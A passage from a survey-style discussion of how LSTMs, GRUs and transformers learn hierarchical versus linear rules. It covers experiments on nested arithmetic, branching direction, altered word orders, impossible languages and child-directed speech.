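Both end on −1, but after the 3 the recursive strategy holds −1 and the cumulative strategy holds 6. Hupkes and colleagues used such differences to find out which strategy their best GRU followed. They trained a linear model, called a diagnostic classifier, to predict the number a given strategy would hold after each symbol from the GRU's hidden state at that point. If a model this simple can predict the number accurately, the GRU is probably keeping track of it. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive values.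 Another classifier predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted, and was right at least 98% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% for those with nine.

The GRU therefore seems to get the right answer without computing the value of each constituent, such as the bracketed expression after the 5, which equals 6. It is sensitive to hierarchy, because the sign of a number depends on the brackets around it, but this is not composition in the strict sense of combining the meanings of phrases.

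The match with the cumulative strategy is imperfect. Brackets close one by one in left-branching expressions such as (((5 − 7) − 2) − 3), but all at the end in right-branching ones such as (5 − (7 − (2 − 3))). The GRU made much larger errors on right-branching expressions, and the diagnostic classifier for the cumulative strategy did badly on them too. Hupkes and colleagues could not explain this, since the cumulative strategy never uses its stored signs in such expressions. Perhaps the GRU relies partly on the sign directly in front of each number. That sign is always correct in the left-branching example, but the right-branching one equals 5 − 7 + 2 − 3, so the 2 is added despite the minus sign in front of it.

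The cumulative strategy also depends on the choice of operators. In (2 + ((3 + 4) × 5)), the running total is 9 when the network reaches the multiplication sign, and it cannot continue correctly unless it has stored the 7 separately. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, trained LSTMs on nested additions and multiplications in which only the last digit of each result counts. The LSTMs scored 99% at the depths used in training, up to five operations, but 74% at depths of seven and eight.

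The results were similar for ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of digits. For example, [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]] equals 6, the median of 4, 8, 5 and 9 rounded down. *ListOps* (2018) reports that a small tree-structured LSTM solved the task but a sequential LSTM ten times its size did not. On a version that strictly controlled nesting depth, Csordás and colleagues' LSTMs scored 99% up to depth five and 71% at depths seven and eight.

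### Reading in the order of composition

*On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models* (Paperno, 2022) examined the effect of branching direction with phrases that are closer to English. The language describes a world of four people, Ann, Bill, Garry and Donna, each of whom has exactly one child, parent, friend and enemy. The network reads a phrase and has to name the person it refers to. One version of the language has left-branching phrases such as "Ann's child's friend", and the other has right-branching phrases such as "the friend of the child of Ann".

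Paperno trained the networks with a curriculum, which means that easier examples came first. Training started with the names alone, and after every ten passes through the data Paperno added phrases that were one content word longer. The test phrases were new ones of the greatest length in training. The average accuracies of ten LSTMs and ten GRUs, in per cent, were:

| Content words in the test phrase | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
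|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching, with curriculum | 94 | 92 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Left-branching, all lengths from the start | 34 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| Right-branching, with curriculum | 9 | 35 | 16 | 30 | 17 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the networks learned to interpret phrases only when these branched to the left and the curriculum was in place.

Direction matters because of what the network has to remember between words. Suppose the relations are these:

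| | Ann | Bill | Garry | Donna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Donna | Ann | Bill | Garry |
| Friend | Garry | Donna | Ann | Bill |

For "Ann's child's friend", the network can start with Ann, move to Donna at "child" and then to Bill at "friend". It has to store only one person at a time, so four states are enough for four people. In "the friend of the child of Ann", the name comes last, so the network first has to store a function that gives the answer for each possible name: Ann to Bill, Bill to Garry, Garry to Donna and Donna to Ann. With $k$ people there are $k^k$ such functions, or 256 for four people, and Paperno points out that training cannot realistically cover all of them.

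The network could instead store the words "friend" and "child" and apply them in reverse order once it has read the name. LSTMs can hold such short lists, as the proofs about brackets showed. But the name is the last word, so the network would have to apply every stored relation in the few computations that remain after reading it.

The networks that failed on right-branching phrases mostly ignored everything except the end of the phrase. They gave the same answer for "the enemy of Ann", "the friend of the enemy of Ann" and "the child of the enemy of Ann". This may explain why their scores alternate between below and above chance. For phrases with three content words, the answer is always wrong, provided nobody is their own friend, enemy, parent or child. For phrases with four, it is sometimes right by accident, because the friend of someone's friend is that same person.

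Csordás and colleagues obtained the same contrast with lookup tables. Each table maps eight symbols to symbols from the same set, and the network has to apply several tables in a row. LSTMs trained on one to five tables scored 100% on nine and ten tables when the input symbol came first and the tables followed in order of use. When the whole sequence was reversed, they scored 22% on nine and ten tables and only 59% on the lengths used in training. Bidirectional LSTMs, which read the sequence both ways, scored 100% in either order. But they scored only 57% at depths seven and eight on ListOps, where the first operation to compute is often in the middle.

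### Simple phrases first

In Paperno's experiments, the networks trained without a curriculum saw the same short phrases as the others, so the order of the examples mattered. It may have mattered partly because short phrases are rare. Of the 18,567 training phrases in the seven-word condition, only 20 have one or two content words, and without a curriculum these have little influence on the weights. But in the three-word condition, such phrases make up 20 of the 71, and accuracy without a curriculum was still only 34%.

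The best pace for introducing new lengths depended on the architecture. When Paperno added a new length after every twenty passes instead of ten, the GRUs scored at least 99.7% at every length, while the LSTMs fell to between 42% and 73%. A curriculum that suits one architecture can therefore make another look incapable of composition.

The networks also needed many examples of composition. Someone who knows that Ann's child is Donna and that Donna's friend is Bill can work out who Ann's child's friend is without having heard a phrase of that length. Paperno's LSTMs got no three-word phrases right when their training included none. Their average accuracy rose to 61% when training included 20% of these phrases, 89% with 60%, and 98% with 80%. They could then interpret longer phrases without training on them. LSTMs trained on phrases with up to three content words scored 98% on phrases with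 five and 77% on phrases with seven, while GRUs scored 95% and 96%.

In theory, short examples should help. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates between $k$ tables given in the input and $k$ hidden tables that the network must learn. If all the examples have the full number of steps, a learner needs data or computation that grows exponentially with $k$. The proof covers learners that rely on averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent, so it is not specific to one architecture. If the training data also includes shorter compositions, a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only as a power of $k$. This holds whether the short examples come first or are mixed with the long ones, so the theory does not explain why Paperno's recurrent networks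 needed them first.

### Fifty thousand LSTMs

Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, can learn composition in one training run and not in the next. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) measured how often this happens, using tables that map each three-bit string to another. If table *g* turns 001 into 110 and table *c* turns 110 into 111, then the answer to "gc:001" is 110111, the intermediate result followed by the final one.

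They first checked that an LSTM can represent a compositional solution. They designed a code for what its hidden state should hold at each step, such as which table to apply now and which one next, and trained the LSTM to follow it. They then taught the network eight tables one at a time. It gave correct answers for 96% of all inputs to single tables and pairs of tables, even though it had never been trained on the answers for pairs.

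Next, they trained 50,000 LSTMs of the same design with no such help. Each network first learned eight tables individually, then trained on a mixture of single tables and all 64 ordered pairs. For each pair, the training data left out two of the eight input strings. Almost all the networks mastered the training data, but their average accuracy on the omitted inputs was 19.6%. About 2% scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%.

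Whether a network succeeded apparently depended on the random order of the tasks and of the weight updates, not on its starting weights. Liška and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights by training 1,000 more networks from those of one of the best networks and 1,000 from those of one of the worst. The two groups did about equally well.

A planned order also had an effect, but in the opposite direction from Paperno's curriculum. When Liška and colleagues left out the single tables and trained only on pairs, the share of networks above 90% rose from 0.75% to 5.55%. The difference may be due to how the short examples relate to the long ones. "Ann's child's friend" begins with "Ann's child", so a network that processes the shorter phrase correctly is already in the right state to read the next word. The successful table networks, by contrast, seemed to treat "gc" as a single code, unrelated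 to *g* and *c*. They could fill in missing inputs for a pair they had trained on, but they did not generalise well to new pairs. They had therefore learned a weaker form of composition than their scores above 90% suggest.

The low success rate is not inherent to LSTMs either. Csordás and colleagues' networks composed tables perfectly when the input symbol came first, whereas Liška and colleagues' task puts the table names before the string. Csordás and colleagues also trained on longer compositions and represented each string as a single symbol, so input order may be only part of the explanation.

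An LSTM can therefore learn to compose, but its design doesn't make this likely, and whether it does depends heavily on the training examples and their order. The evidence that starting weights don't matter is more limited, because Liška and colleagues drew them all at random from between −0.1 and 0.1. Weights chosen to favour composition could still make a difference.

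## The same network trained on altered languages

Paperno's networks could interpret "Ann's child's friend" but not "the friend of the child of Ann", so the same network can succeed or fail depending on the word order of its language. This effect is hard to study by comparing natural languages, because any two of them, such as English and Basque, differ in many respects at once, as do the texts available in them. Researchers have therefore altered a few properties of a language at a time and retrained the same network on each version.

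### English in six word orders

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, started from newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with trees. A program moved each verb's subject and object to new positions, together with all the words that belong to them. It also replaced English agreement with suffixes that show the number of both subject and object, much as Basque verbs do. For example, *-kon* marks a plural subject, *-kar* a singular subject and *-ker* a plural object. The sentence "they say the broker took them out for lunch frequently" then looks like this in two of the versions:

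| Order | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object (SVO) | they say-kon the broker took-kar-ker out frequently them for lunch |
| Subject–object–verb (SOV) | they the broker them took-kar-ker out frequently for lunch say-kon |

The clause about the broker is the object of "say", so in the SOV version the whole clause comes before that verb.

The program then deleted one verb from each sentence. A bidirectional LSTM with 150 units read the words on both sides of the gap and predicted whether the missing verb's subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular, plural or absent. The results below are percentages averaged over four runs. Attractors here are other arguments of the same verb.

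| Order | Sentences with attractors for the subject | Subject accuracy | Sentences with attractors for the object | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 13.2 | 95.4 | 2.6 | 87.3 |
| SOV | 78.1 | 90.6 | 17.0 | 79.2 |
| VOS | 69.5 | 89.5 | 2.6 | 84.0 |
| VSO | 6.7 | 95.1 | 16.1 | 82.8 |
| OSV | 14.8 | 93.6 | 30.0 | 78.9 |
| OVS | 8.1 | 95.7 | 16.4 | 83.7 |
| Random for each sentence | 32.2 | 88.6 | 14.4 | 74.1 |

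Among the fixed orders, the network was worst at identifying the subject's number in SOV and VOS, where the object stands between subject and verb. The frequency of attractors accounted for 61% of the variation in subject accuracy and 43% of the variation in object accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to a recency bias, a tendency to link a verb to the nearest candidate. The low scores for random order are weak evidence about bias, because no learner could tell who saw whom in "the lawyer saw the doctor" if either noun could be the subject.

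The correlation could also reflect distance or nesting, since an SOV order can put an entire clause between a subject and its verb, as it does with "they" and "say" above. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore tested the recency bias with ambiguous data. They removed every sentence with a direct object from the SOV and VOS training sets. In SOV, the remaining sentences fit both a rule that the subject is the argument nearest the verb and a rule that it is the first argument of the clause. They then tested the network on several kinds of sentence:

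| Test sentences | SOV, subject accuracy | VOS, subject accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object differs in number from the subject | 60.3% | 48.3% |
| Object has the same number as the subject | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| No object, but another noun of the opposite number intervenes | 79.2% | 83.1% |

An object misled the network far more than a noun inside the subject phrase did, such as "losers" in "The gap between winners and losers will grow". The network could therefore distinguish a verb's arguments from the nouns inside them, which requires some sensitivity to hierarchy. But the training data still contained sentences like the one about the gap, which gave the network evidence for that distinction.

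Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the networks adopted the recency rule, a stronger conclusion than the scores support. A network that always chose the nearest argument would score 0% on the first row, and one that always followed the competing rule would score 100%. Scores of 60% and 48% suggest that the networks followed no consistent rule. The four runs gave similar scores, which rules out some networks having learned one rule and some the other. Still, the object clearly biased their answers towards the wrong grammatical number. Both rules concern the order of a verb's arguments, so the test shows a preference for recency but not whether the networks prefer hierarchical rules in general.

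The problem nearly disappeared when Ravfogel and colleagues added case suffixes that marked each noun as a subject or object and as singular or plural. Subject accuracy rose from 89.5% to 98.9% in VOS and from 88.6% to 99.2% with random word order. Even suffixes that marked only number raised VOS accuracy to 96.9%. The recency bias thus seems to matter mainly when the language provides no clearer sign of which noun is the subject.

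### Word frequencies and memory

Instead of rearranging English grammar, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, removed different amounts of structure from English text and measured the effect on a task that has nothing to do with grammar. An LSTM read a sequence of fixed length and had to name the word in the middle. The test sequences were always random strings of the 100 rarest words, so knowledge of English could not help at that stage. With 50 hidden units, the longest sequences that the LSTM could handle were:

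| Training sequences | What they keep from English | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn with equal probability | Nothing but the vocabulary | 10 |
| Words of a text in random order | Word frequencies | 20 |
| Chunks of 5 or 10 words in random order | Frequencies and short-range order | 40 |
| Chunks of 50 words in random order | Frequencies and longer-range order | 60 |
| Intact text | Everything | 160 |

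An LSTM trained on intact text could recall a word from about 80 positions back by counting. In a larger network trained on 300-word sequences, the cell state predicted the current position almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.998). The activity of two units rose steadily up to the middle word and then fell to nearly zero. Training on natural language had thus improved an ability that depends only on linear position.

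Two of the results count against the idea that intact text helps because of its hierarchical structure. Chunks of 50 words are longer than most sentences and so preserve much of their phrase structure, yet they raised the limit only to 60, from 40 with chunks of five words. With more hidden units, LSTMs trained on words in random order could handle every length tested, up to 300, while those trained on equally probable words still failed beyond 10, even with 800 units. Natural word frequencies were therefore enough for a large network, without any phrases.

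Liu and colleagues hypothesise that natural data makes training easier because the network can partly reduce its error by, for example, guessing common words or phrases. When all words are equally probable, the error hardly falls until the network has found the full solution. In support of this hypothesis, accuracy on held-out English improved earlier than accuracy on the random test strings. The hypothesis concerns what helps training in general rather than what favours hierarchical rules.

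A later study, *Injecting structural hints* (2023), tested the value of nesting for transformers by training them on an artificial language before a natural one. Artificial languages with nested pairs of symbols helped far more than languages with simple, regular patterns. But languages whose pairs could cross, and so were not nested, helped even more. Practice with long-distance links may therefore matter more than practice with hierarchy.

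### Sixty-four artificial grammars

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, object that the altered versions of English were not neutral. Ravfogel and colleagues moved subjects, objects and verbs but kept English order inside phrases, such as adjectives before nouns. In natural languages, the order inside phrases tends to correlate with the order of subject, object and verb, so keeping the English order might have given the more English-like versions an unfair advantage.

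White and Cotterell instead wrote a small grammar with invented words and six switches, each of which reverses the order in one kind of construction. One switch sets whether the subject comes before or after the verb phrase, and another whether the object comes before or after the verb. With English words, these two switches would give:

| Subject | Object | "The cat eats the mouse" becomes | Language with this order |
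|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verb phrase | After the verb | the cat eats the mouse | English |
| Before the verb phrase | Before the verb | the cat the mouse eats | Japanese |
| After the verb phrase | After the verb | eats the mouse the cat | Malagasy |
| After the verb phrase | Before the verb | the mouse eats the cat | Hixkaryana |

The other four switches control the position of adjectives, relative clauses, prepositional phrases and words such as "that" in "I think that the cat eats". Six switches give $2^6 = 64$ languages. Each sentence has a version in every language, and the versions differ only in word order.

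For each language, White and Cotterell trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers, each on 8,000 sentences. They measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity in all 64 languages, while the transformers did much better with some word orders than with others. The orders that transformers handled best did not match the ones most common in human languages. They did about equally well with SOV, the most common order, and OVS, one of the rarest.

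White and Cotterell point out that the LSTM result contradicts the preference for SVO that Ravfogel and colleagues found. But the two results may be compatible. The artificial grammar marks every subject and object with a particle, which gives the same kind of information as the case suffixes that had almost removed the effect of word order. Perplexity also averages over all the words in a sentence, so a few extra agreement errors might barely change it. An LSTM could have a recency bias in verb agreement and still have the same overall perplexity on all 64 languages.

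All 64 languages have nested phrases. The LSTMs' even performance therefore suggests that the order of phrases does not affect how well they learn a language, but it does not show whether the presence of phrases does. Testing that requires languages whose rules do not depend on phrases.

### Impossible languages

Some linguists call a language "impossible" if it breaks constraints that all human languages are thought to obey. A standard example is a language that places "not" after the third word of every sentence, because syntactic rules in human languages refer to phrases, not word counts.

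Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, retrained the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on three altered versions of Wikipedia. In each version, a marker at a random point in the sentence shows where the alteration begins. The agreement test used sentences whose subject comes before the marker and whose verb comes after it:

| Version | What follows the marker | Example | Accuracy |
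|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The rest of the sentence, backwards | The man whose dog MARKER apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| Repeated | One word 23 times, then the rest | The dog MARKER bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | Each remaining word replaced according to a fixed code | The man whose dog MARKER and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

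None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the LSTM has no bias towards the grammars of human languages. The evidence for this is limited. They had only four runs per version, with standard errors of up to 4.6 points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of six points. The text before each marker was still ordinary English, from which the network could learn agreement. But the LSTM learned to carry a subject's number across a passage without any phrase structure, so it cannot have a strong bias against such languages.

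Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull linked to this study in a 2023 *New York Times* essay. They argued that programs such as ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally well and therefore differ fundamentally from people.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, challenged this claim by training the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer, on altered copies of BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words. They used five seeds for each copy. Some copies shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed way. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, a marker for the verb's number appeared four words after the verb instead of directly after it. In all three groups, GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on the version closest to English, but the difference was large only for some of the shuffles. GPT-2 also learned to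 place the marker four words after the verb, although less well than it learned to place it directly after.

Whether a difference in perplexity reveals a bias depends on the alteration. Suppose a reversible alteration $T$ turns each sentence $s$ of $n$ words into another of the same length. A perfect learner would give the altered sentence the same probability as the original:

$$p_T(T(s)) = p(s)$$

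The perplexity of a sentence is $p(s)^{-1/n}$, so it would not change either. A higher perplexity after reversal must therefore come from the learner. Random shuffling, however, would raise perplexity even for a perfect learner, because ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders and the learner would have to spread its probability over all of them. Kallini and colleagues found the highest perplexity on randomly shuffled text, but this is not evidence of a human-like bias.

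Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's preference comes from information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. This is related to a recency bias and need not involve hierarchy. Reversing a whole sentence keeps the words of each phrase together, in reverse order, while reversing only part of it can split phrases. A learner that relied on phrases should find the partial reversal harder, but GPT-2 found it slightly easier. The comparison of number markers also doesn't isolate hierarchy, because the English-like version both avoids counting and puts the marker closer to the verb. A more informative test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker at the end of a phrase, at a similar average distance from the verb. Tim Hunter argued in 2025 that such comparisons with rules based on constituents were missing.

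### What counts as a preference

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance (p = 0.892). In most comparisons, the learning curves for the real and altered languages were nearly the same. The real language was easier in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence.

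This count gives tiny and large differences equal weight, and Ziv and colleagues apparently trained only one network on each version. They also divided text into words differently from Kallini and colleagues and used different training settings. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a sound measure of how easily a model learns a language should not be so sensitive to them. In both studies, many of the differences are small.

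Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the languages GPT-2 had trouble learning were either random or more complex than English. When each sentence length has its own fixed shuffle, for example, the learner in effect has to learn many languages at once. They think any theory would predict difficulty there. The important result, in their view, is that language models learn several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which people supposedly cannot do.

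Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that Kallini and colleagues found every altered version harder than English. They also deny that a model must fail at impossible languages to be informative about human ones. They think the relevant biases are soft constraints, which make some grammars easier to learn without excluding the rest and may also be useful for tasks other than language. Even people may not fail at impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which German speakers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. However, Mitchell and Bowers had noted that the participants responded faster to the natural rules, and that activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, increased only when they learned those rules.

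Bowers and Mitchell are right that difficulty with random text shows nothing about human-like biases. Their objection is weaker for fixed shuffles. A perfect learner would do equally well on these and on English, so GPT-2's difficulty with them does reflect some bias. Futrell and Mahowald are right that a bias can exist without making any language unlearnable, but none of this establishes that the bias favours hierarchy. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose using a model's successes and failures to identify its biases, then changing its architecture to see which changes make it more like people. They suggest, for instance, that limiting a model's memory might strengthen its preference for nearby information.

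### Larger models and LSTMs

The gap between real and altered languages is smaller in larger transformers. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that placing the number marker four words after the verb raised perplexity by 32.9% in GPT-2, 13.2% in a Llama model with three billion parameters and 1.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion. The gap did not shrink for randomly shuffled text, as expected if no learner can recover the missing order. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger models' better grasp of meaning. But these models had been trained on large amounts of ordinary text before they were trained on the altered languages, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of earlier training.

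Their GPT-2 results also disagree with those of Kallini and colleagues about phrases. Reversing the whole sentence raised perplexity by only 1.1%, while reversing part of the sentence raised it by 9.9%. A learner that relies on intact phrases would show this pattern, but so might one that struggles with two word orders in the same sentence.

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 with LSTMs on English and two altered versions. One reversed every sentence. The other added "not" at the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of those with an odd number. GPT-2's average error at the end of training was:

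| Training text | English | Reversed | "Not" placed by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 3.54 | 2.73 |

The LSTM's learning curves for the three languages were closer together than GPT-2's on both corpora. Wang and Ma suggest that LSTMs may lack a bias towards natural language that GPT-2 has. But they trained each model only once per condition, so they could not measure variation between seeds, and they describe the comparison as purely descriptive.

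Another reason for caution about the GPT-2 results is the size of the reversal effect. On BabyLM, the errors for English and reversed English differ by 0.73, or about a factor of two in perplexity, which is the exponential of the error. Kallini and colleagues and Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects of reversal in GPT-2, and Ziv and colleagues usually found no advantage for the original. The contrast between the architectures may therefore depend partly on an unusual run or on differences in training.

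The LSTM result has more support because it matches what Mitchell and Bowers found for agreement and White and Cotterell found for word order. But an LSTM that learns reversed English as easily as English might be using phrases in both, since reversal keeps the words of each phrase together.

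## Which training sentences lead to hierarchical rules

Altering a language changes nearly every sentence the learner reads, but researchers can also leave English as it is and change which sentences the learner sees. The second method is more relevant to the argument about children, who hear ordinary English but few sentences that would distinguish the two rules for questions.

### Speech to children

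In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on what adults say to children, using the North American part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They removed the children's own words, which left 9.6 million words, and used 90% of these for training. American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the full set is slightly below the low end of that range. Its sentences average 5 words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia.

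The networks predicted this text well. Over ten seeds, the LSTMs had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the transformers 19.7, while a model based on five-word sequences had 24.4. Yedetore and colleagues then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and formed six questions from each, by moving one of the two auxiliaries to the front and deleting one or neither from its old place. The networks gave the highest probability to each type of question in these percentages of cases:

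| Question | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (correct) | 12 | 6 |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 14 | 21 |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | 14 | 16 |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | 39 | 31 |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | 20 | 25 |
| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? (linear rule) | 1 | 1 |

Choosing at random would give 17% for each question. The networks therefore preferred the correct question less often than chance, but they almost never preferred the one that follows the linear rule throughout. They most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which differs from the correct question only in its first word, so they had failed to connect the auxiliary at the front with the main verb "try". Yedetore and colleagues suggest that the two architectures had similar preferences because they were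 trained on the same text.

In a second experiment, the networks learned from 10,870 real examples to turn statements into questions, such as "you can spell your name" into "can you spell your name?". They chose the right first word for nearly all new questions of this kind. But when the statement's subject had a relative clause, both LSTMs and transformers followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training first on the rest of the CHILDES text made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less so. For some pairs of auxiliaries, transformers usually put the same one first regardless of its position in the statement, which fits neither rule.

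Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner needs stronger biases than these networks have to generalise as children do from words alone. Their results show that a learner can predict speech to children well and still get questions wrong. They acknowledge that some other general-purpose learner might succeed, but they think it more likely that the learner needs a hierarchical bias, since LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose models of text. This last inference is less secure, because the same kind of text can have a different effect when the training procedure changes.

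In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) trained transformers to fill in missing stretches of text, then trained them further on ambiguous examples based on McCoy and colleagues' tasks. Speech to children, which is simpler than Wikipedia or web pages, produced a hierarchical preference with about a tenth as much text. The results differ from those of Yedetore and colleagues, perhaps because the networks filled gaps instead of predicting the next word, or because they learned the tasks from 100,000 generated examples instead of about 11,000 real ones.

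A more recent study also seems more favourable to LSTMs. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 10 to 100 million words. The smaller training sets were mostly transcribed speech. Neural networks could score above chance on constructions including questions after only 10 million words, although they improved less than children do as input grew. But the test compares the correct question only with one like "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which follows the linear rule throughout. Yedetore and colleagues' networks preferred this type in just 1% of cases, so a network could pass the newer test and still prefer one of the other wrong questions.

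### Indirect evidence in ordinary text

Children and networks might learn about a construction from sentences that do not contain it. To find such sentences, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) trained transformers on the English Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues used. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they estimated how the network's preference for correct sentences would change if a given training sentence were weighted slightly more. They excluded sentences that contained the phenomenon and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text.

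Removing the influential sentences and retraining from scratch lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences were more likely to share part of the phenomenon's structure. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect.

Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3. The networks therefore seem to have learned English constructions separately instead of learning a general rule that English is hierarchical. Dai and colleagues did not test LSTMs, but the experiments with filtered text in *Finding Structure in Language Models* show that LSTMs learn from indirect evidence about as well as transformers do.

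### Centre-embedded sentences

McCoy and colleagues' question data contain indirect evidence too. In half of the examples, the network has to copy a statement, and some of those statements have a centre-embedded clause. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) tested whether these centre-embedded sentences lead transformers to learn the hierarchical rule.

In "The newts that my yak does see do fly", a network that predicts each word from the previous ones has to choose between "do" and "does" after "see". The nearest noun, "yak", and the nearest auxiliary, "does", are both singular, but the correct choice depends on "newts". Looking back a fixed number of words would not work either, because a longer relative clause would move "newts" further back. In "The newts do see my yak that does fly", by contrast, each auxiliary comes at most two words after its noun. Qin and colleagues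 call sentences like this right-branching, because they add clauses only at the end.

Qin and colleagues changed only the copying examples in the training data and trained 50 transformers with different seeds on each version. None of the transformers learned the hierarchical rule when there were no copying examples or only right-branching ones, but most did when the copying examples were all centre-embedded. All the networks were perfect on ordinary test questions.

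The failures alone are weak evidence about hierarchy. Without centre-embedded copying examples, a network never sees a relative clause on a subject, so it may fail because such sentences are unfamiliar. Networks trained with only right-branching copying examples in fact scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. When 1% of the copying examples were centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%, so the networks were applying the linear rule consistently. A few centre-embedded sentences thus made the structure familiar without favouring the hierarchical rule, while a large number did favour it. This comparison is stronger evidence that the networks learned something about hierarchy from these sentences.

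Making just 1% of the copying examples right-branching, and the rest centre-embedded, greatly reduced hierarchical generalisation. This result is harder to explain, because the 50,000 question examples were already all right-branching and 500 more hardly changed the overall mixture. But the added examples meant that a sentence's structure no longer always revealed the task. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, every centre-embedded sentence had to be copied and every right-branching one had to become a question. This link may have contributed to the success of that version.

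The effect of centre embedding also appears in the tense task, which needs no copying examples. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. With 5%, most networks scored below chance on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", in which only a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. By 50%, most networks succeeded on both these sentences and centre-embedded ones. Every training set contained both kinds, so unfamiliar structure cannot explain the low scores at 5%. The added sentences did not rule out the linear rule either, since all the training examples still fitted it. However, some networks may have matched the verb to the first noun, a shortcut that this task allows.

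### Runs that switch between rules

With mixed training data, some of the transformers never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, but on the generalisation set it rose and fell repeatedly. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by total variation, the average change in generalisation accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|$$

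They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 training steps, and $|T|$ is the number of changes measured. A run with accuracies of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 has a total variation of 1.0 / 4 = 0.25, while a run with accuracies of 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 has a total variation of 3.0 / 4 = 0.75.

Nearly all the stable runs ended with scores close to 0% or 100%, which means each consistently followed one rule. When 10% of the copying examples were right-branching, stable runs that differed only in their seed ended in both groups, so their average score would describe almost none of them.

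Ahuja and colleagues found a possible reason for the switching. They took a transformer that was right on 30% of the generalisation set and removed some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words each position draws on, without changing the remaining weights. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule, and removing another left one that never did. The same procedure found neither subnetwork in untrained networks. Both subnetworks remained for most of training, so small changes in their relative influence could switch the whole network's answers. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule. This explanation may not apply to every network, because transformers with one head per layer generalised fairly well without containing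 either subnetwork.

Nobody has measured total variation in the recurrent networks. If they switch in the same way, some of the large differences between seeds that McCoy and colleagues found could be due to when training stopped.

### Diversity and the simplest grammar

Whether a network learns a rule at all depends on the diversity of its data, which Qin and colleagues define as the number of different syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so together they count once. With 50,000 centre-embedded copying examples, the results were:

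| Different trees in the copying examples | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
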